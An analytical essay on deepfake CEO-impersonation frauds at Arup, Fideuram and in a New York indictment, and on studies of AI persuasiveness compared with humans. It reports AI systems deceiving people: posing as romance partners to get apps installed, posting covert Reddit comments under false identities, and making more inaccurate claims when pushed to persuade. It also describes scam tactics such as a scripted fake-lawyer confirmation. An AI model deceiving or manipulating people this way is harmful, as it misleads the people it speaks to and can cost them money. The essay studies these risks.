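In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office got a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message said that a secret transaction had to be carried out, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee was suspicious, but *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that he put his suspicions aside after joining a video call with the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

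Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Hong Kong police said the criminals had built the deepfakes from video and audio they found on YouTube, Hong Kong Free Press reported. They had recorded the footage in advance, and it included no dialogue with the employee. He then made 15 transfers, averaging about US$1.7 million each, to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in the UK.

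Accounts differ on how long this took. The South China Morning Post reports that the transfers were spread over a week, while Prakash says a week passed between the first message and the start of the company's inquiry. The police received a report on 29 January. The pressure of the call may explain his actions if he made all 15 payments in an afternoon, but if he paid over a week, he had several nights to think it over, and it is more likely that he believed the deal was real.

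The Arup case is probably the best single piece of evidence for the deception reading, because the employee doubted the initial message until a fake meeting removed the doubt. But a recording can't answer questions. Prakash suggests asking a person on a suspicious call to turn their head or pick up a pencil, and admits that this could be awkward. It would be especially so with the chief financial officer and several colleagues watching. A junior employee is likely to listen when senior people hold a meeting to give instructions, so the fake only had to be good enough to convince someone who would not interrupt.

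The number of people on the call may also have mattered. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when two fellow teachers refused to go on. The Arup employee instead saw what looked like a group of colleagues who all accepted the plan. Nobody can tell from one case whether the faces or the apparent agreement persuaded him.

He could have stopped the fraud by calling head office before the first transfer instead of after the last. None of these reports mentions a colleague who had to approve the payments.

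### Fideuram

The victim at Fideuram was the bank's chairman, Paolo Molesini. On 23 February 2026 he received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender, which owns Fideuram.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), the most detailed account in English, follows a seizure decree from the Court of Milan. It reads like a translation from Italian, so its finer details may be inaccurate. Molesini noticed that the message came from a different number than the one he had for Messina, but the familiar tone and the references in the message convinced him. The fake Messina said that Intesa was urgently buying an international bank and that the money had to go through Fideuram to prevent a leak.

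The newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which broke the story, described a different pretext. *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (Avico, 2026) summarises it as practical reasons that kept Intesa from making the transfers itself. Either version would explain why a bank of Intesa's size needed a subsidiary to pay for its acquisition.

Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which also follows *Corriere*, says that Molesini then took a call from someone claiming to be the managing partner of the Italian office of A&O Shearman, an international law firm. Molesini knew the real partner personally and thought he recognised his voice. Two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) say that the callers used AI to copy the voice. The impostor asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and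 sent him a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

Molesini still needed someone to make the payments, so the criminals also sent a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, posing as Fideuram's chief executive. They told him that Molesini would soon contact him about urgent and confidential transfers, which Molesini then did.

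The payments began that same day. This is how they break down in the decree, with the amount for 24 February worked out from the total:

| Date | Transfers | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | €4.98m | A Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI |
| 24 February | 6 | €47.6m | Other Portuguese companies |
| 25 February | 4 | €42.6m | An account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong |

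On 25 February, Banco BPI told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram then uncovered the fraud through its own checks. Reuters's sources give Fideuram more of the credit for noticing. Banks recovered much of the money, but between €36 million and €39.5 million is still missing, depending on the report. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that the criminals converted at least €36 million into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors are investigating a foreign suspect, and Reuters says that no Fideuram executive is under investigation.

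Molesini could have ended the fraud on the first day by calling Messina on the number he already had. The head of treasury was in a harder position because his order really did come from the chairman. If he had phoned Molesini to check, Molesini would have confirmed it in good faith. He needed to phone the chief executive, whose message was the only fake one he had seen. Two people handled the payments, but this gave little protection because the criminals had reached both of them first.

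Molesini's actions are hard to describe as unquestioning obedience. The chief executive of the parent company does outrank the chairman of a subsidiary in practice, but Molesini received reasons for the deal and for the secrecy, signed documents and a call from a man he knew. Nearly €100 million was also a normal sum for an operation of this kind, according to Il Post, which notes that Fideuram manages €450 billion. Still, he noticed that the number was wrong and did not call the correct one. He may have been fully convinced, or unwilling to look as though he doubted Messina. The published accounts fit both explanations.

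### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Police had arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. They are presumed innocent, and everything below about the scheme is an allegation that no court has tested.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. That term usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, and nothing in the alleged scheme required it. The indictment refers only to artificial intelligence, according to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the announcement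 doesn't name the tools or explain how the imitation worked.

Prosecutors say the group went after people in accounting who could approve large payments. One of them worked at a major New York investment bank. On 8 October 2024 this employee received an email in the chief executive's name, saying the company needed to bring them into a deal. The email came through an electronic signature service, with a confidentiality agreement attached and the name of an outside lawyer to contact about a compliance call later that day. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) names DocuSign as one of the services the group used.

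In the full scheme, the group next called the employee by phone or video, using AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes his or her face. The fake chief executive then sent the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. Another member of the group played the lawyer and eventually told the employee where to send the money. Brinsa adds that the group generally used the names of real lawyers, often from the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked up the name would find a lawyer who did work at that firm.

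Soall allegedly posed mainly as lawyers from the United Kingdom. Prosecutors say he worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". In it, the lawyer explains that the company being acquired is publicly listed, so "confidentiality is a greater priority", and mentions insider trading. The lawyer also addresses a question that a careful employee might ask, saying that the chief executive "said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd" and that nobody had been yet.

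An employee who asks the question in that line is looking for a colleague to talk to, and the reply is that there isn't one. The line also makes the question seem like something the chief executive expected, so asking it no longer feels like a sign that anything is wrong. An honest boss might also give the order to keep quiet, since companies do limit who knows about a takeover, and people who trade on the news do go to prison. Ordering an employee to keep an acquisition secret is well within a chief executive's authority, unlike Chikli's orders to deliver cash to a toilet stall, which were far outside a bank president's.

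The employee in New York authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's operations department stopped it before the money left. Brinsa notes that the indictment doesn't explain why. The department may have had a rule about new accounts, or somebody may have found the payment odd.

About a month later, the same approach allegedly worked on a bank in Rhode Island, which lost $2,684,580. The sums were nearly the same, and an employee at each bank believed the story and decided to pay. The outcomes differed because of the last factor in the earlier formula, the chance that nobody stops the payment. Two cases are too few to tell how often a back office makes that difference, or whether the Rhode Island bank had weaker checks or just worse luck.

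ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the other victims that prosecutors describe, with their losses:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
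| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. Prosecutors have not said publicly who lost the other $97 million, or how.

### Why a lawyer follows the executive

The order of the two roles makes sense. The executive has the rank to ask for the payment. The lawyer seems to have no stake in whether the employee obeys, and so looks like an independent witness to the deal.

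The mistake this produces can be put in numbers. A rule from probability describes how a new piece of evidence should change the odds that a deal is genuine:

odds after = odds before × P(lawyer confirms | genuine) / P(lawyer confirms | fraud)

Suppose an employee thinks the deal is as likely to be genuine as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A real lawyer would confirm a real deal 95% of the time. The employee assumes criminals could get a lawyer at a major firm to vouch for a fake deal only 5% of the time. The confirmation then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the employee becomes 95% sure the deal is genuine.

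But if the criminals supply the lawyer, the lawyer confirms every fake deal, so the right multiplier is 0.95 / 1 and the odds should barely change. The employee would get real evidence by calling the number on the law firm's own website, but not by calling a number in the email.

The colleagues on the Arup call also appeared to vouch for the message, though no lawyer was involved. The WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of treasury served as apparent confirmation too. In all these cases, the criminals supplied confirmation to people who might otherwise have looked for it themselves.

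Splitting the roles also has practical advantages. Once the fake chief executive has handed the employee over to the fake lawyer, he doesn't have to stay on the line and risk a mistake. The lawyer can spend as long as necessary on account numbers and paperwork. An employee who has never heard this lawyer speak has no voice to compare him with, so a person with a good script could play the part without any software. At Fideuram, by contrast, the criminals reportedly impersonated the boss only in writing and used the cloned voice for a lawyer the victim knew.

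These tactics predate AI. The FBI's 2016 alert described callers who posed as lawyers handling confidential matters, and Chikli's fake bank president passed victims on to a fake secret agent. The ABA Journal's *Florida man impersonates general counsel, law firm partner in fake Epstein probe* describes an earlier case in which prosecutors charged Jonathan Ghertler with taking over $1 million from companies by posing as prominent people in finance and law. They said he also posed as a partner at an international law firm when he spoke to the federal agents investigating him. Williams mentions a ring whose members posed as executives and asked employees to pay for "secret" takeovers. One member went to prison for it in 2018.

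### Rank, secrecy and realism compared

| | Arup | Fideuram | New York bank (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who was deceived | Finance employee | Chairman, then head of treasury | Employee who could authorise transfers |
| Supposed source of the order | Chief financial officer | Parent company's chief executive | Chief executive |
| Reason for secrecy | Secret transaction | Bank acquisition | Confidential deal |
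| Second voice | Colleagues on the video call | Lawyer the chairman knew | Outside lawyer |
| Form of the fake | Recorded video | Text messages and a cloned voice | Email, and in the wider scheme AI voice or video |
| Reported sign of doubt | Suspicion of the first message | Unfamiliar number | None |
| First outsider to raise the alarm or expose the fraud | UK head office, after payment | Portuguese bank, after payment | Back office, before payment |

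The executive's rank and the demand for secrecy are the same in every column, but the fakes vary a good deal. The largest single loss came from the case in which the criminals impersonated the boss only in text. Realism may still matter, because the size of the loss mostly reflects whom the criminals reached. Molesini could move €95 million because he was the chairman of a bank, while an accounts clerk who saw a perfect video would have had access to much less money.

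These cases support the compliance reading less than one might expect. On that reading, people often pay while they still have doubts. The Arup employee had doubts, but by the available accounts he lost them before he paid. Molesini noticed something wrong and then found reasons to discount it. The criminals forged signatures, used real lawyers' names and filmed a whole meeting, so they evidently thought it was worth a lot of effort to make their victims believe them. That effort would have been unnecessary if a bare order from the top were enough.

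However, this evidence may be unreliable because we know about the victims' state of mind only from what they later told employers, police or prosecutors. Someone who has just sent a large sum to fraudsters will find it much easier to say that the fake was convincing than that he had a bad feeling and paid anyway. Milgram's participants had a similar incentive when they explained themselves to the experimenter.

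In an older case, from 2019, the head of a British energy firm transferred $243,000 because he thought he was talking to the chief executive of the parent company. Nixon Peabody's *Deepfake of CEO's voice used to steal thousands in U.K. cybercrime* (2019) reports that he recognised the man's "slight German accent and the melody" of his voice. The criminals then asked for a second transfer and a third, but these requests made him suspicious and he didn't complete them. For this victim at least, doubt about an implausible story was enough to stop him obeying, even though the voice had convinced him the first time.

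The last row of the table may be the most useful to a company. The people who exposed or stopped these frauds had not been part of the secret conversation. They hadn't heard the voice or signed the confidentiality agreement, and no fake executive had told them to hurry. Secrecy therefore protects the fraud as much as realism does, because it leaves the decision to people the criminals have already spoken to. This pattern also calls for some caution, because a fraud usually becomes known only when it reaches someone outside it.

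### Which cases become public

We know about these frauds because they were huge, and mostly because they worked. Fideuram lost the money in February 2026, and its chairman resigned in March, citing personal reasons. The public learned about the fraud in late September. A day after the news broke, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported similar frauds of €24 million and €2 million against two other banks. A company that loses a smaller sum has good reason to keep quiet, and one that hangs up on an impostor has almost nothing to report. The failed attempt in New York is public only because it became part of a criminal case.

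The indictment allows a rough guess at how many attempts fail. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), reports that the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. The six listed victims lost $5.3 million each on average. If the others lost similar amounts, there were about 24 victims in all:

$129 million / $5.3 million ≈ 24

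Even if the group approached only 2,000 companies, that is a success rate of 1.2%. The unlisted victims may have lost much less, though. If they lost $500,000 each, there were about 200 victims, or 10%. These figures suggest that most companies the group approached paid nothing, but they don't measure how well the fake calls worked, because many of the targets may have received only an email.

Newspapers also prefer frauds that involve deepfakes. A $5 million loss to a forged invoice is less likely to make international news than the same loss to a video call with fake executives. The famous cases therefore make AI look more common, and realism more important, than they would look in a random sample of payment frauds.

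On the other hand, the same indictment suggests that official counts of AI fraud are too low. The alleged scheme ran for about 20 months, from July 2024 to February 2026. If the money came in at a steady rate, the group took about $77 million in 2025. That is more than twice the $30.3 million in losses the FBI recorded that year from all business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI. Some victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI. Others probably complained without knowing that the chief executive's voice was a clone.

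## How strong is the evidence that AI persuades better than people?

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (quoted in University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, quotes one commentator who thought the idea had no substance yet and another who thought some AI systems already had this ability.

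Claims that AI persuades better than people may rest on different standards. An AI could be more persuasive than an average person, more persuasive than a paid expert, or able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Meeting one of these standards doesn't mean meeting the next. For example, a firm's best salesperson may still fail with most customers.

### Better than an average person?

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and an AI could influence the answers in a quiz. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer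 or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude wanted 67.5% of the time and the answer the human persuaders wanted 59.9% of the time. Both figures include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so it is more useful to compare their scores with those of people who worked alone:

| Quiz takers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% |
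| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

When Claude argued for false answers, quiz takers got about 15 fewer questions right per 100, roughly twice the drop caused by human persuaders. But its lead shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first. Quiz takers followed it less often after it had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the AI was not clearly more persuasive than people overall. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so this experiment compares AI only with the lowest standard.

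In the same year, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined Liu and colleagues' experiment with six other studies, which had 17,422 participants in total. They measured the difference between AI and human persuaders with a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average result for AI − average result for people) / standard deviation

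Across the 12 comparisons in these studies, the AI systems and the people were about equally persuasive on average. The difference between them (g) was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, where the standard deviation measures how much results vary from person to person.

This average combines results that differed a good deal, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The type of AI model, the format and the topic could each explain those differences, as well as why later studies found AI ahead.

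The models were old, as the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which predate GPT-4. Nearly half of all the participants came from a single paper, in which an early Claude model did about as well as political advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le, who co-wrote that paper, then ran a similar comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), testing seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments. In the first, four chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds.

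The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, raising opposition to an increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The video estimate came from the earlier paper because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead of the video. The old and new comparisons were so alike that better models are a likely reason for the different result. But a chatbot that typed about 600 words over seven turns had far more opportunity to persuade than a video of under a minute. The experiment shows that AI can beat a common campaign tool, but it doesn't show whether AI can beat a person in conversation.

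The format probably matters too. Seven of Hölbling and colleagues' 12 comparisons used a single written message, and AI seems to persuade better in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found that written arguments by GPT-4 persuaded readers no more than neutral text did. Conversation may also help AI more than it helps people, because someone writing a single message can take their time, but in a chat they have to think and type while the other person waits.

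The topic is a less likely explanation. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed all three factors together, AI's performance relative to people was worse in politics than in health. Yet most of the later studies in which AI came out ahead were about politics. The analysis is fragile because it estimates the effects of several factors from only 12 results. It implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and the researchers warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

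The finding of no difference is therefore a reasonable summary of how older models performed, mostly when writing single messages, but it is weak evidence of how newer models perform in live conversation.

### Better than a paid expert?

The strongest evidence on experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

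The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, moved people by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Change compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
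| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The tournament winners were the top performers among 1,154 online workers who competed at the same task over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and practised on real participants. They earned a bonus for each conversation, and the best could win £1,000.

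Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued policy in the first two experiments, and found no good evidence that any of them was more persuasive than the average AI.

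The researchers then tested whether coaching could close the gap. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions, in which they could argue with the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and see what it would have said at any point. After coaching, their effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

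The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its answers to roughly match the debaters. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, but in this test it took about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

At the same length and speed, the AI was about as good as a coached debater, so it won by writing more and faster. That is still an advantage, because nobody who uses an AI to persuade people has to limit either. But the experiment may have exaggerated it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker could narrow the gap by pasting in a prepared answer.

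The fourth experiment measured money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence:

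21.3 / 6.6 ≈ 3.2

The ratio is less certain than it looks because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as high as 11.6 pence, which would make the AI less than twice as effective. The 14.7 pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable. Much of it came from larger gifts, since the AI persuaded only six more people in every 100 to give anything.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. People had also just received the money as a bonus, so giving it away was less of a sacrifice than giving from their own savings would be. Text chat may have been a poor test of the canvassers too, because someone who is good at raising money in person may rely on tone of voice, or on how awkward it is to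 walk away.

The debaters are also an imperfect standard, because they train to win over judges and did only slightly better than the tournament winners. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and so might someone the other person already knows and trusts. Their results show that AI beats several kinds of expert at persuading strangers by text.

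### Why did the AI win?

The proposed explanation is that AI can supply a lot of relevant information very quickly. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, such as statistics or statements about what a policy had done elsewhere, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and people.

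Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had similar results. In their December 2025 study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one or more of 707 political issues. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is better than people, but it compared ways of making AI persuasive. The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, and using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.

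It is less clear that the number of claims is what persuades people. The coached debaters made 1.6 (54%) more claims per conversation than before, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were, so either the debaters' claims were better or something else compensated for having fewer. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages also affected more than the number of claims. People rated the slowed version lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it. They also rated it lower for how well it understood them, though by only about half as much.

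Chen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots the same instruction to use facts and evidence, and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations were more persuasive when the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition, but not when they contained more sources and numbers. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, though, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced.

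Information may also matter less for actions than for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that providing information caused the increase, and AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. A change in someone's opinion during an experiment is therefore weak evidence about what they will do.

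Liu and colleagues suggest that AI may also persuade better because it sounds more confident. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders in their quiz, and messages with more of these words persuaded people more often. But in the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI systems used fewer such words than their human rivals and still won. The best-supported explanation is that AI gains a lot from writing more and faster, because the researchers tested that directly. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from the facts themselves.

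### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the 2025 study, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

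False claims don't seem to be the reason these systems persuade. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model trying to make many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

People were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the contests with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

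Accuracy matters more when the position is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The systems could substantially raise or lower belief. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much less able to promote the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Some developers can therefore limit this kind of persuasion, but only in models they control.

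### Able to move almost anyone to almost anything?

None of these effects comes close to this standard. More than half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI. In the quiz, Claude failed to talk people into the wrong answer more often than it succeeded, though presumably few of them cared much about a trivia question. The 2025 team estimated that an AI using every effective method would move people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, which is a large change but only about a quarter of the full range.

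Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

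All of these experiments also paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to commercial ones and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others had the normal version, followed by one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

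Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. This corresponds to a shift of about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, compared with 21 points for the conversation.

The main obstacle was getting to the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and by the end 60% had. If the hidden persuasion had no effect on the other 40%, its average effect on those it reached was:

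0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant could bring the subject up in passing only once per session, so it rarely had the chance to build a long argument. AI was very persuasive in the open conversation, but the experiment shows that most of the persuasive effect measured in experiments depends on having someone's attention for 15 minutes.

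Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these systems, and that there is no evidence of them changing minds outside studies. But covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds. Linch describes an experiment in which Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts were more successful than 98% of real users. The accounts also used false identities, in one case that of a rape victim, so the result reflects deception as well as argument. It also comes from people who had already asked to hear the other side.

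Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and rates today's AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. But Linch is judging a much wider set of skills than the experiments test, including building relationships and shaping mass opinion. The experiments are better evidence of how well AI can change a stranger's mind in one conversation.

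By that measure, AI has met the first standard. It has also met the second in live text conversations with strangers, at least against the experts researchers have tested. AI is probably already superhuman in that setting, in the sense that it persuades better than the best humans, though nobody has tested it against leading negotiators or this thoroughly in speech. It is still far from meeting the third standard. People changed their minds by moderate amounts, mostly for a few months at most and on questions where changing their minds had few consequences for them. None of the experiments tested whether the same skill would help an impostor.

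## Does a more persuasive AI make a more dangerous impostor?

In the contests with human experts, AI moved opinions by about 13 points and elite debaters moved them by about 8. That doesn't mean an AI posing as a finance director would succeed about one and a half times as often as a human con artist. Both persuasion experiments and fraudulent payment orders involve talking somebody into something, but they have little else in common.

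| | Persuasion experiment | Fraudulent payment order |
|---|---|---|
| Source of influence | Facts and arguments | The identity the caller claims |
| Time needed | A conversation of about 15 minutes | One message or call, though some frauds run for days |
| Outcome | A changed opinion, which mostly fades within months | A transfer, which the victim may never get back |
| What defeats it | Counterarguments, loss of interest, time | A conversation with the person the criminal is impersonating |

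### Why opinion points don't convert into payments

A persuasion experiment measures an average shift on a scale, but a clerk either pays or doesn't. Suppose each clerk's willingness to pay a deposit is a number from 0 to 100, and he pays if it reaches some threshold. Suppose also that willingness is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, and that an AI raises each clerk's willingness by 13 points.

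| Threshold for paying | Clerks who pay before the shift | Clerks who pay after it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 66% |
| 95 | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The same 13 points add about 25 payments per 100 clerks in the first case. In the second case they add fewer than three, but that makes the number of payments five times as large. Nobody has measured the threshold for a real payment, so we can't tell which of these answers is right, or whether the right one is somewhere in between.

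Even this example assumes that the clerk pays because of his opinion of the deal, and a clerk who is following an order may not have one. If he does, changing it may not change what he does, since effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiment. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also reports that Google DeepMind found that an AI's success at manipulating people in one area did not predict its success in another, across areas that included simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements. This makes it unlikely that results on immigration policy would carry over to bank transfers.

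### What a persuasive impostor could add

The best argument for a link is that a conversational system could respond when the clerk hesitates. It could answer almost any question immediately, keep its story consistent for weeks and talk to thousands of employees in their own languages. A recording like the one at Arup can't respond, and a script like the alleged "Lawyer Call" covers only the questions its author expected.

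Posing as someone's boss would also help an AI get the long conversations in which it persuades best. AISI notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a study, but an employee who thinks the finance director is calling has little choice.

The strongest evidence that AI can use conversation to get people to do what it asks comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance-baiting scams. In these scams, criminals build an online relationship with a victim and then steer them towards a fake investment. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. The AI split up its messages, added typos and waited before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the AI, and 18% (roughly four) for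 the human.

The AI and human partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners also had only six hours of training and did this as part of their regular jobs, so they were probably less skilled and less motivated than real scammers. The AI gained people's trust by paying attention to them, and one participant called it "a very good listener". That kind of trust takes days to build, whereas a boss has authority from the start.

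Criminals have been slower to rely on AI for the final stage of a scam, when they get large sums out of the victim. The same researchers interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations between late 2024 and 2025, and all reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But across 145 insider accounts, people said that the gangs left the final stage to their most skilled human operators. Insiders also said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI, though falling AI prices may have changed that since.

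A more persuasive AI may not make a much more dangerous impostor, because a fraudulent order usually contains little argument, just an amount, a deadline, an account number and a demand for secrecy. More conversation could hurt the criminal by giving the clerk who receives the order more details to check.

Persuasion also works only on the people the AI talks to. The operations department that stopped the New York transfer did not talk to the impostor, so a more persuasive impostor would not have swayed the department.

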